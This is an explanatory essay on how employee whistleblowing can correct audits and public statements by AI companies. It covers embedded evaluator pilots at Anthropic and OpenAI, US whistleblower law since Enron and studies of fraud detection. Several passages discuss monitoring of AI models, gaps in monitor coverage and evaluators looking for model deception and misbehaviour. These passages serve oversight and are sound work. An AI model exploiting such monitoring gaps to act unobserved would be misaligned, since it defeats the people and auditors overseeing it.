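# Whistleblower protections and internal reporting as checks on AI company audits and public statements

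## How an employee's report can correct an audit or a company statement

Whistleblower protections are laws and company policies that shield workers from punishment when they report suspected wrongdoing or danger. They matter at AI companies because outsiders learn how the most capable models behave before release, and how well a company follows its own safety rules, mainly from what the company publishes and what it shows to an auditor. An audit here means an examination, by someone outside the audited team, of whether a company's claims about its systems or conduct are true. The people who do the work often know more than the auditor. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who takes such knowledge to someone able to act on it, either internally, such as through a company hotline or a board committee, or externally, such as to a regulator, a legislator or the press.

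In a hypothetical case, a company tells its evaluator, an outside organisation that tests its models or examines its practices, that an automated monitor watched every model during internal testing. An engineer knows that one model ran for nine days with no monitor, because a colleague had moved it to new machines and nobody reconnected the logging. The evaluator tests the models, reads the monitoring policy, looks through the alerts and concludes that the claim holds. More testing would not have revealed the gap. As Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deception by AI models, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, including whether the company's monitors cover all deployments. The engineer could correct the evaluator's conclusion by reporting that the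 model ran unmonitored and when.

### Four ways to mislead

The company in this example made a false statement. Auditors have a fair chance of catching a false statement on their own if records show the truth and the auditors can access them. They compare the list of models with the monitoring logs and look for mismatches. But the company supplies both the list and the logs, and the comparison won't reveal a model that is missing from both.

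A company can also mislead by saying only true things while leaving out a fact that would change the reader's conclusion. Something close to this happened in August 2026, when Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private text put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The case is mild because the public wording matched the central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too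 low. METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had given it the private text.

Selective access is harder to detect. The company shows the auditor real logs, transcripts and staff but chooses which ones, so the auditor reads nine days of records from the monitored models and none from the other model. Auditors can list the requests that the company refused, but they depend almost wholly on someone inside the company to tell them about material they never thought to request.

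Finally, a true statement can become false later without anyone having lied. The company did monitor every model in October, but in November it started a new one without a monitor and never corrected what it had told the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a conclusion accurate on the day of assessment may mislead within days or weeks. It recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse when those conditions fail. An auditor who is still on site might notice the change. If the auditor left in October, the engineer could still notice and report it, because the engineer is there every day.

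### What auditors can see in late 2026

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much an auditor must take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole organisation. Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and the paper judges that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically and organisationally feasible yet. Readers of a current audit therefore have to allow for the possibility that the company deceived the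 auditor about something important.

Staff interviews are one partial remedy. Brundage and colleagues include them in the non-public information that auditors should receive, along with training processes and governance records. But the auditor chooses whom to interview and what to ask, so the engineer with the nine-day gap may not be interviewed. The paper's eight design principles, as its summary states them, include no way for an employee to approach the auditor unasked.

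Internal auditors, who work inside the company and report to its board, also use interviews. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) counts interviews as operational evidence, alongside incident records. Internal auditors should in principle have unrestricted access, which outsiders rarely get. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance of any kind yet covered whether companies comply with their safety frameworks, the published documents on how they will assess and limit severe risks. Employees are best placed to check whether companies keep these commitments.

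Since then outside evaluators have gained more access inside AI companies. In February and March 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and see their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, who would verify that the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. An embedded assessor is an evaluator with staff inside the company and roughly this kind of access. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun this work. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic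 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, a point Boero (2026) made in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove evidence. It had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR shared its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it did so. The public therefore knows that evidence is missing, and roughly how much, but still cannot check the reasoning.

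*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is some evidence of independence. The review agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would have left out. Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority, as a company can in any voluntary arrangement of this sort.

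OpenAI's version is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work.

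Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with privileged access to a few models and selected alignment tests, and says this is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more. Transluce will publish its requests for more access and which ones OpenAI declined. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. If the unmonitored model in the example were internal, Transluce could tell the committee about it but not the public.

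Apollo Research has more time, with a team of six for four months, and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes the term that matters most for employees, which bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer can be mistaken and a company deserves protection from hearsay. But it means Apollo can use an employee's unattested word only as a lead. The engineer can tell Apollo which nine days to look at, but Apollo then needs the logs, and OpenAI helped set the limits on its access to them.

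*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the British research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalating concerns. Pilots of six weeks and four months fall well short of continuous assessment, so statements can easily become outdated after the assessors leave.

A political promise underlies both companies' programmes. In late September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a commitment, one of four, to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) objects that under a voluntary regime a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. Koch helps AI whistleblowers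 and is not a neutral source, but the published terms support at least part of the objection, because OpenAI approves the people involved, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions.

### How much a few reports add

A small calculation shows why it is worth making reports easier even where audits are good. Suppose that auditors working alone would find a particular concealment with probability *a*. Suppose also that *n* employees know about it and that each reports it with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The concealment survives only if the auditors miss it, with probability 1 − *a*, and every one of the employees stays silent, with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of discovery is therefore

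1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose auditors have a 20% chance of finding a problem on their own, and ten employees know about it. If each employee has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of discovery is about 28%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 52%. With employees still at 1%, auditors would have to raise their own success rate from 20% to 47% to achieve the same result. These inputs are illustrative, not measured, but over a wide range of values, a small change in each employee's willingness to report has a large effect when many people know about the problem and a much smaller one when few do. With three employees at 5%, the chance of discovery is only 31%, so a company can lower it just by keeping awkward facts within a small group.

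The simple formula's weak point is its assumption that employees decide independently whether to report. Ten employees of one company have the same employer, may hold much of their wealth in the same shares, and all see what happens to a colleague who speaks. News of OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026, for example, reached all the remaining staff at about the same time. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten everyone is too afraid to report, and in the tenth each person reports with probability one half. The average willingness is still 5%, but the chance of discovery drops from 52% to 28%, about what it was when each person had a 1% chance of reporting. Shared swings in mood around a fixed average can never raise the chance of discovery when more than one person knows. This is because (1 − *q*)^*n* is a convex function of *q*, so fearful periods lower the chance by at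 least as much as bolder periods raise it. The formula therefore overstates the benefit of reassuring one brave person and understates the benefit of removing a fear common to all ten.

The formula is also crude because it counts every report as a discovery, although a manager may bury the report or the reporter may have misread the facts. It can also understate the chance of discovery, because it treats the audit and the reports as separate efforts. An auditor who hears from the engineer and has access to the logs is almost certain to find the unmonitored model, rather than having a 20% chance.

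### Leaks, disagreements and warnings

An employee's disclosure is whistleblowing if it concerns suspected wrongdoing or danger and goes to someone who can act on it. Someone who tells a journalist the launch date of an unreleased model has leaked a secret, but has not reported wrongdoing or danger. A report of suspected wrongdoing or danger can still be whistleblowing when it goes to a journalist, since the press can be an external reporting channel. Companies have an interest in calling both kinds of disclosure leaks.

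If the engineer thinks the monitor is too lenient and says so in a meeting, that is ordinary disagreement. The company has hidden nothing, and colleagues with the same facts may reasonably think otherwise. METR and Anthropic disagreed in this way about the early warning threshold. The engineer would have something to report if the company then told its evaluator that the engineers were unanimous.

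A public warning about risk is the hardest kind of report to classify. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity and wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Several current Anthropic employees said much the same under their own names, and dozens of members of Congress called for action, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Coxon was reporting a danger to people with power to act, but his post identified no false statement by Anthropic and no fact that the company had kept from an auditor. One could read it as a complaint about omission, that the companies' staff believed something worse than the public had grasped, but his colleagues' open agreement makes it hard to accuse the companies of concealment. The warning also gave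 evaluators no record to check, as they would have for a claim that a monitor was not running on a given day.

### The default legal position in the United States

An engineer who has such a record may still have little legal protection. No general federal statute protects private-sector workers in the United States from retaliation for whistleblowing, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Federal protections instead cover particular industries and subjects, such as railway workers who report safety violations and workers in food processing. State protections vary. California's general statute protects reports that an employer has broken a law or regulation, while Illinois also covers a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Where no statute applies, judge-made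 law in many states forbids dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, but workers can rarely predict how a court will apply it. Telling an evaluator something untrue about monitoring may break no law, and in that case a statute limited to lawbreaking would not protect the engineer who reports it. California has since passed a separate law for frontier AI companies.

Secrecy rules narrow the options further. Many technology workers sign broad confidentiality agreements. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these against whistleblowers, but the Institute for Law and AI notes that the mere existence of an agreement can deter a report. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An outside evaluator is not an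 official and is usually not an attorney, so an engineer who gives the evaluator secret details of the unmonitored model without the company's permission cannot count on that immunity. One choice for lawmakers is whether to protect reports to auditors.

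## Financial audits since Enron: US whistleblower rules and what studies of fraud found

The United States has done more to help employees correct audits in finance than in any other field. Most of the rules date from the collapse of Enron, an energy trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them to partnerships that it treated as independent. Accounting practice at the time allowed this if outside investors supplied at least 3% of a partnership's capital and bore the risk on it. Enron secretly put up cash to back part of the outside investors' money in one partnership, Chewco. Joseph Berardino, who ran Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, told Congress that Enron had hidden this arrangement from Andersen. But Andersen knew about and approved other partnerships, including some that relied on Enron's own shares to back their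 promises to cover Enron's losses. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, came across the losses in the summer of 2001. In August she sent the chairman, Kenneth Lay, an unsigned letter warning that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals", and then met him. Lay referred the matter to Enron's usual law firm, which had worked on some of the deals and agreed not to second-guess Andersen's accounting. In October the firm advised that no wider investigation was needed. Watkins had also called a former colleague at Andersen, who told the partners in charge of the Enron audit. Her warning reached the chairman and the auditor within about a week, and neither told investors. Two days after her meeting with Lay, a lawyer at the firm advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate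 whistleblowers from dismissal.

### Sarbanes-Oxley: a channel, a duty to auditors and a ban on retaliation

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 requires every listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors, who hire and oversee the auditor. The committee must set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including a confidential, anonymous channel for employees. An employee like Watkins can now write to directors who do not work for the chairman. Section 301 does not specify how the committee should investigate complaints or require it to pass them to the auditor. It covers only accounting and auditing, although a company can let its hotline take complaints on any subject.

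Section 303 forbids officers and directors, and people acting under their direction, to mislead or pressure the accountant who audits the company's financial statements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, put this into effect through Rule 13b2-2. The rule forbids officers and directors to make materially false statements to the accountant or to omit material facts the accountant needs to avoid being misled. For example, a chief financial officer breaks the rule by showing the auditor a genuine contract but withholding the side letter that cancels it. The rule protects only accountants, so an executive who hides an unmonitored model from an AI evaluator such as METR does not break it.

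Under Section 806, a company may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of any SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The report must go to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone working for the company who has authority to investigate misconduct. The list does not include the press, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) a federal appeals court refused to protect two Boeing employees who had taken their concerns about the company's internal audit work to a newspaper. The list does not name outside auditors either. An employee could argue that an accountant hired to examine the company's books counts as someone working for it, but the argument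 is weaker for an AI evaluator that the company has given access but not hired.

The employee must first complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can sue in federal court. An employee who wins can get reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses.

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that section 806 also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed and advised the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public companies but, like most mutual funds, had no employees, so a law that covered only public companies' employees would have protected nobody working for them. Under this ruling, staff of an evaluator working under contract for a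 listed AI company could argue that the law protects them if the evaluator punishes them for reporting fraud on the AI company's shareholders. The law gives the evaluator itself no claim if the AI company ends its access in response to an unwelcome finding.

### Dodd-Frank: rewards, and limits on secrecy agreements

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, added financial rewards for whistleblowers. A person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected, if the penalties exceed $1 million. In 2023 one person received $279 million. Total awards have since fallen sharply, to $60 million in the SEC's 2025 financial year, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Debevoise. The guide lists closer scrutiny of claims as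 one explanation.

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted under the same act, forbids any action to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement that they could face dismissal if they discussed the matter without approval from KBR's lawyers. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from contacting it, but acted because the wording could deter people. The Institute for Law and AI raises the same concern about broad agreements at technology companies. Debevoise notes that the current SEC gives such cases less priority.

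Dodd-Frank also has its own ban on retaliation, with better terms for employees than section 806. They can go straight to federal court, have at least three years to do so and can recover double back pay. Digital Realty Trust, a property company, dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, soon after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. He sued under Dodd-Frank, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held unanimously that the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC, so he did not qualify. An employee at a listed company who reports only internally still has section 806, but at an unlisted company the same employee may have no federal protection at all. The ruling gives a cautious employee a reason to write to the SEC before telling a manager, or at the same time, which works against companies that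 want to hear of a problem first.

### *Murray v. UBS* and the contributing-factor standard

A ban on retaliation does little for employees who cannot prove why they were dismissed. Employers rarely write down that they are punishing a report, and they can usually find some other fault to cite. Section 806 addresses this with the contributing-factor standard. The employee must show that the report more likely than not played some part in the punishment. The employer then loses unless it proves by "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter test, that it would have done the same without the report.

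Trevor Murray's case tested the first half. Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS and wrote about the market for securities backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that his published research reflected his own views. According to the official summary in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of the trading desk pressed him to make his research more helpful to their business. He told his supervisor, who advised him not to alienate the desk and later recommended removing him from his job, despite recently giving him a strong performance review. UBS then fired him. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like hostility towards him for reporting.

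The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An employer that treats someone worse because of a report has broken the law even if the manager likes the employee and only finds the report inconvenient. UBS had argued that innocent employers would then lose cases over ordinary dismissals. The court answered that the second half of the standard protects them, because an employer can win by showing that it would have dismissed an otherwise identical worker who had never reported anything.

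The hypothetical engineer in the previous section worked for a company that had left one model unmonitored for nine days. If the company were listed and the engineer's report qualified for protection, but the company dismissed the engineer a month later for missed deadlines, the engineer could point to the timing and to a message in which the manager complained about the report. The company would then have to produce strong evidence about the deadlines, perhaps records that it had dismissed other engineers for similar delays. The company holds most of that evidence, which is a good reason to place the burden of proof on it.

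Murray still lost his award in February 2025, when the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. Insurance Journal (2025) reported the court's holding that a factor must actually help cause the dismissal, and that it is not enough that reports generally tend to lead to dismissals. UBS no longer had to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills. UBS's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) defined a contributing factor as one with "a share in bringing about" the dismissal, a definition taken from the Supreme Court's 2024 opinion. On November 24, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025).

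UBS had dismissed Murray in 2012, and the litigation had by then run for more than thirteen years. About a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the standard he helped to establish, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), so it matters well beyond finance. The length and outcome of his case are also relevant to anyone considering relying on that standard.

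### Which AI companies these rules reach

Section 806 applies to companies that have securities registered under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 or must file regular reports with the SEC, and to subsidiaries included in those companies' consolidated accounts. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been covered for years. Two more AI developers came under the section in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26 and began trading in November after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering so far, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Anthropic's employees therefore gained section 806 protection only this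 autumn, and the rules on audit committees and against misleading accountants now also apply to the company.

OpenAI is still outside section 806. In June it gave the SEC a confidential draft of its IPO paperwork (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but a draft does not register any securities. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). An OpenAI employee could try to rely on *Lawson* by arguing that OpenAI is a contractor to a listed company, but would probably also have to show that the report concerned fraud on that company's shareholders.

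The Dodd-Frank rules are broader, because securities law also forbids fraud in the sale of private shares. An OpenAI employee who tells the SEC that the company deceived its investors can seek an award and is protected from retaliation under Dodd-Frank. Rule 21F-17 also binds unlisted companies. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. In 2024, whistleblowers relied on the same rule in a complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements.

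Section 806 also has a geographic gap. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a federal appeals court held that it did not protect an Argentine who worked abroad for a US company's foreign subsidiaries. A researcher at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London may therefore have to rely on British law.

The whistleblower rules probably exclude more AI employees because of what they report than because of who owns their company or where they work. If Anthropic told investors in an SEC filing that it monitored every internal model, and an engineer knew of one it did not monitor, the engineer's report could well qualify for protection, provided the engineer reasonably believed the false statement would matter to investors. If Anthropic had made the claim only to METR, the engineer would have to explain how a false statement to an evaluator defrauded shareholders, perhaps by arguing that METR's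 published conclusions influence the share price. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous would have no fraud to report if the company had described the danger fully and accurately in its filings. A stock market listing helps whistleblowers mainly because listed companies must make many more statements to investors, with legal consequences if they are false.

The SEC also has to be willing to act. In February 2025 it set up a unit to pursue fraud involving emerging technologies, including AI. But by the end of March 2026, the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise.

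### Who reveals corporate fraud

The best-known study of how frauds come to light is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010). The researchers started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 frauds, including Enron, described here as alleged because the companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing. For each case, the researchers read roughly 800 news items to find out who first exposed the problem. They credit Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, because Watkins's letter became public only after the scandal had broken.

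In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own board or managers revealed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for about 14.5%, industry regulators and the media for 13% each, auditors for about 10%, and the SEC for 7%. Dyck and colleagues explain the employees' lead by noting that employees often learn of a fraud through their ordinary work, while the SEC has to look for it. The figure for employees may be too low, since a journalist or short seller credited with a discovery may have had a secret tip from an employee.

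Employees and auditors who revealed fraud often suffered professionally. Of the employee whistleblowers named in the sample, 82% said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result. More than a third of all the employee whistleblowers hid their identity. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out in some other way. The auditors who revealed fraud did not win noticeably more new clients to make up for this. The comparison is relevant to AI evaluators because their access to a company depends on its goodwill even when it pays them nothing.

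Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to reveal fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such claims are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. This gap remained when the researchers controlled for regulation and the typical number of management layers in each industry's companies. Weak lawsuits also made up a smaller share of the total in healthcare than elsewhere, which is evidence against the worry that rewards attract baseless accusations. However, this comparison between industries includes only about 27 employee whistleblowers, and healthcare workers may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

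After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the share of frauds revealed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%. Dyck and colleagues link this rise to a new auditing standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. They found no evidence, however, that the whistleblower protections in Sarbanes-Oxley had any effect on employees. Their sample ends in 2004, only two years after the act, so this is weak evidence that protection fails, but it is a reason not to assume that employees will come forward once a law forbids retaliation.

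### How much fraud stays hidden

A study of revealed frauds cannot show how many went undetected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, addressed this problem by studying the aftermath of the fall of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. After Enron collapsed, Andersen's other clients came under intense suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who were wary of taking on another Enron, while journalists and short sellers looked for the next scandal. If fraud had previously been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, any difference in how much fraud was later revealed must reflect the extra scrutiny.

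The calculation is short. Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud, *d* the chance that a fraud comes out in normal times, and *e* the chance that it comes out under the extra scrutiny. Revealed frauds then make up *f* × *d* of ordinary companies and *f* × *e* of Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first by the second cancels the unknown *f*:

(*f* × *d*) ÷ (*f* × *e*) = *d* ÷ *e*

If the scrutiny exposed every fraud, *e* is 1 and the ratio equals *d*. If it missed some, *e* is less than 1 and the ratio is higher than *d*. The method can therefore overstate how much fraud normally comes out, but should not understate it.

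At most about a third of frauds came to light in normal times (best estimate 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), even though securities law, compulsory audits and class-action lawyers were all in place. The estimate varied with the definition of fraud, from 0.29 for securities frauds found by auditors to 0.52 for cases in which the SEC had taken formal action over accounting or auditing. The paper also estimates that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year.

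The weakest assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues tested it with eight measures of fraud or likely manipulation for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. The measures could still have missed a difference, and if Andersen's clients did commit more fraud, the true detection rate would be higher than a third.

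### Where the 40% figure comes from

People who argue for whistleblower laws often cite a figure more favorable to whistleblowers. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) says whistleblower protections are "extremely effective" because they bring out 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. It cites a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal. The numbers closely match the 2016 edition of a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, in which 39.1% of cases were first detected through tips and 16.5% through internal audit. The 2018 edition had 40% and 15%.

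ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest edition, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that the association's members investigated and closed between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to detection in 43% of them, the same share as in the 2024 edition, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). But not every tip comes from a whistleblower. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Employees' tips therefore led to detection in roughly 24% of the cases, well above internal audit's 14% in the 2024 edition but much less than 40%.

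The survey also concerns a different kind of wrongdoing, occupational fraud, which is mostly employees stealing from their employer, for example with false invoices or altered cheques. The median loss in the 2026 edition was $104,000. A company usually welcomes a tip that somebody is stealing from it, but it has much less reason to welcome one that its managers have misled an auditor. The cases are also not a random sample, since they come from the files of professional investigators and so leave out thefts that companies never noticed.

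For the same reason, the share of detected frauds that came from tips is not the rate at which tips detect fraud. A high share can mean that employees report fraud readily or that others detect little of it. If employees reveal 10 of 100 frauds and auditors find another 30, employees account for 25% of the detected cases. If auditors find only 10, the employees' share doubles to 50%, although employees still reveal just 10 frauds and the number undetected rises from 60 to 80.

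Two studies by Dyck and colleagues can be combined to estimate roughly how much fraud employees reveal. If about a third of frauds at large companies are detected, and employees reveal 17% of those, then employees reveal fewer than 6 in every 100 frauds at these companies. Employees may still be the best source investors have, and their evidence often matters in cases that someone else started. But a campaigner who tells legislators that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud is claiming far more than the research supports.

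### What happens after employees report

Other researchers have asked whether internal reports improve a company's conduct. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports from US public companies, supplied by the hotline provider NAVEX Global. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article, Stubben and Welch reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

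These results suggest that a long list of complaints is a sign of a good company rather than a bad one. A plausible explanation is that people use a hotline when they expect managers to act on it. Hotlines were not assigned at random, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the reports from that of the good management that may have encouraged them. Still, for someone auditing an AI company, a safety hotline with no reports is poor evidence that the company has no safety problems.

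Whistleblower reports to the government are associated with tougher enforcement. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call and colleagues matched government records of employees' allegations to federal cases over false financial statements. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and individuals paid larger penalties, guilty executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. Whistleblowers may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. The earlier proceedings are harder to explain this way, because larger frauds would probably take longer to investigate.

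In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017), Jaron Wilde studied companies whose employees had complained to the Department of Labor under Sarbanes-Oxley that they were punished for reporting financial misconduct. Compared with similar companies that had faced no complaint, the accused companies became less likely to misstate their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the improvement lasted at least two years. Some of the improvement may have happened anyway, because companies that behave unusually badly tend to move back towards the average. Still, the study suggests that reporting misconduct can improve a company's behaviour even when the company retaliates against the employee.

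Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested deterrence across the whole market in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Because Dodd-Frank applied to all public companies at once, they used differences in state law to form a comparison group. Some states already rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, so employees could already seek a reward for exposing fraud at a company whose shares were held by such a state's pension fund. Dodd-Frank changed less for these companies than for the rest. After it passed, the likelihood of accounting fraud at the other companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to the companies already covered by state rewards.

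This is the most useful of the four results for lawmakers because it measures deterrence, which a count of tips cannot capture. It also fits the healthcare comparison, where rewards seemed to matter. But the estimate covers Dodd-Frank's whistleblower provisions together, so it cannot separate the effect of the awards from that of the stronger ban on retaliation. It also comes from the act's early years, when companies could reasonably expect the SEC to pay generously. A programme that pays $60 million a year may deter less.

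### What transfers poorly to AI safety

All these studies rely on accounting having settled rules. A fraud examiner can check a company's reported revenue against a published standard, and the company must restate its accounts if they are wrong. Researchers then count the restatements. An employee with the logs could settle a few AI safety claims just as firmly, such as whether a monitor was running on a given day. A claim that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe is harder to check, because companies write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. METR and Anthropic disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold even though they had much of the same evidence. An employee who thinks the risk is higher than the company says may be right, but there is no accepted standard for showing that the company misstated it.

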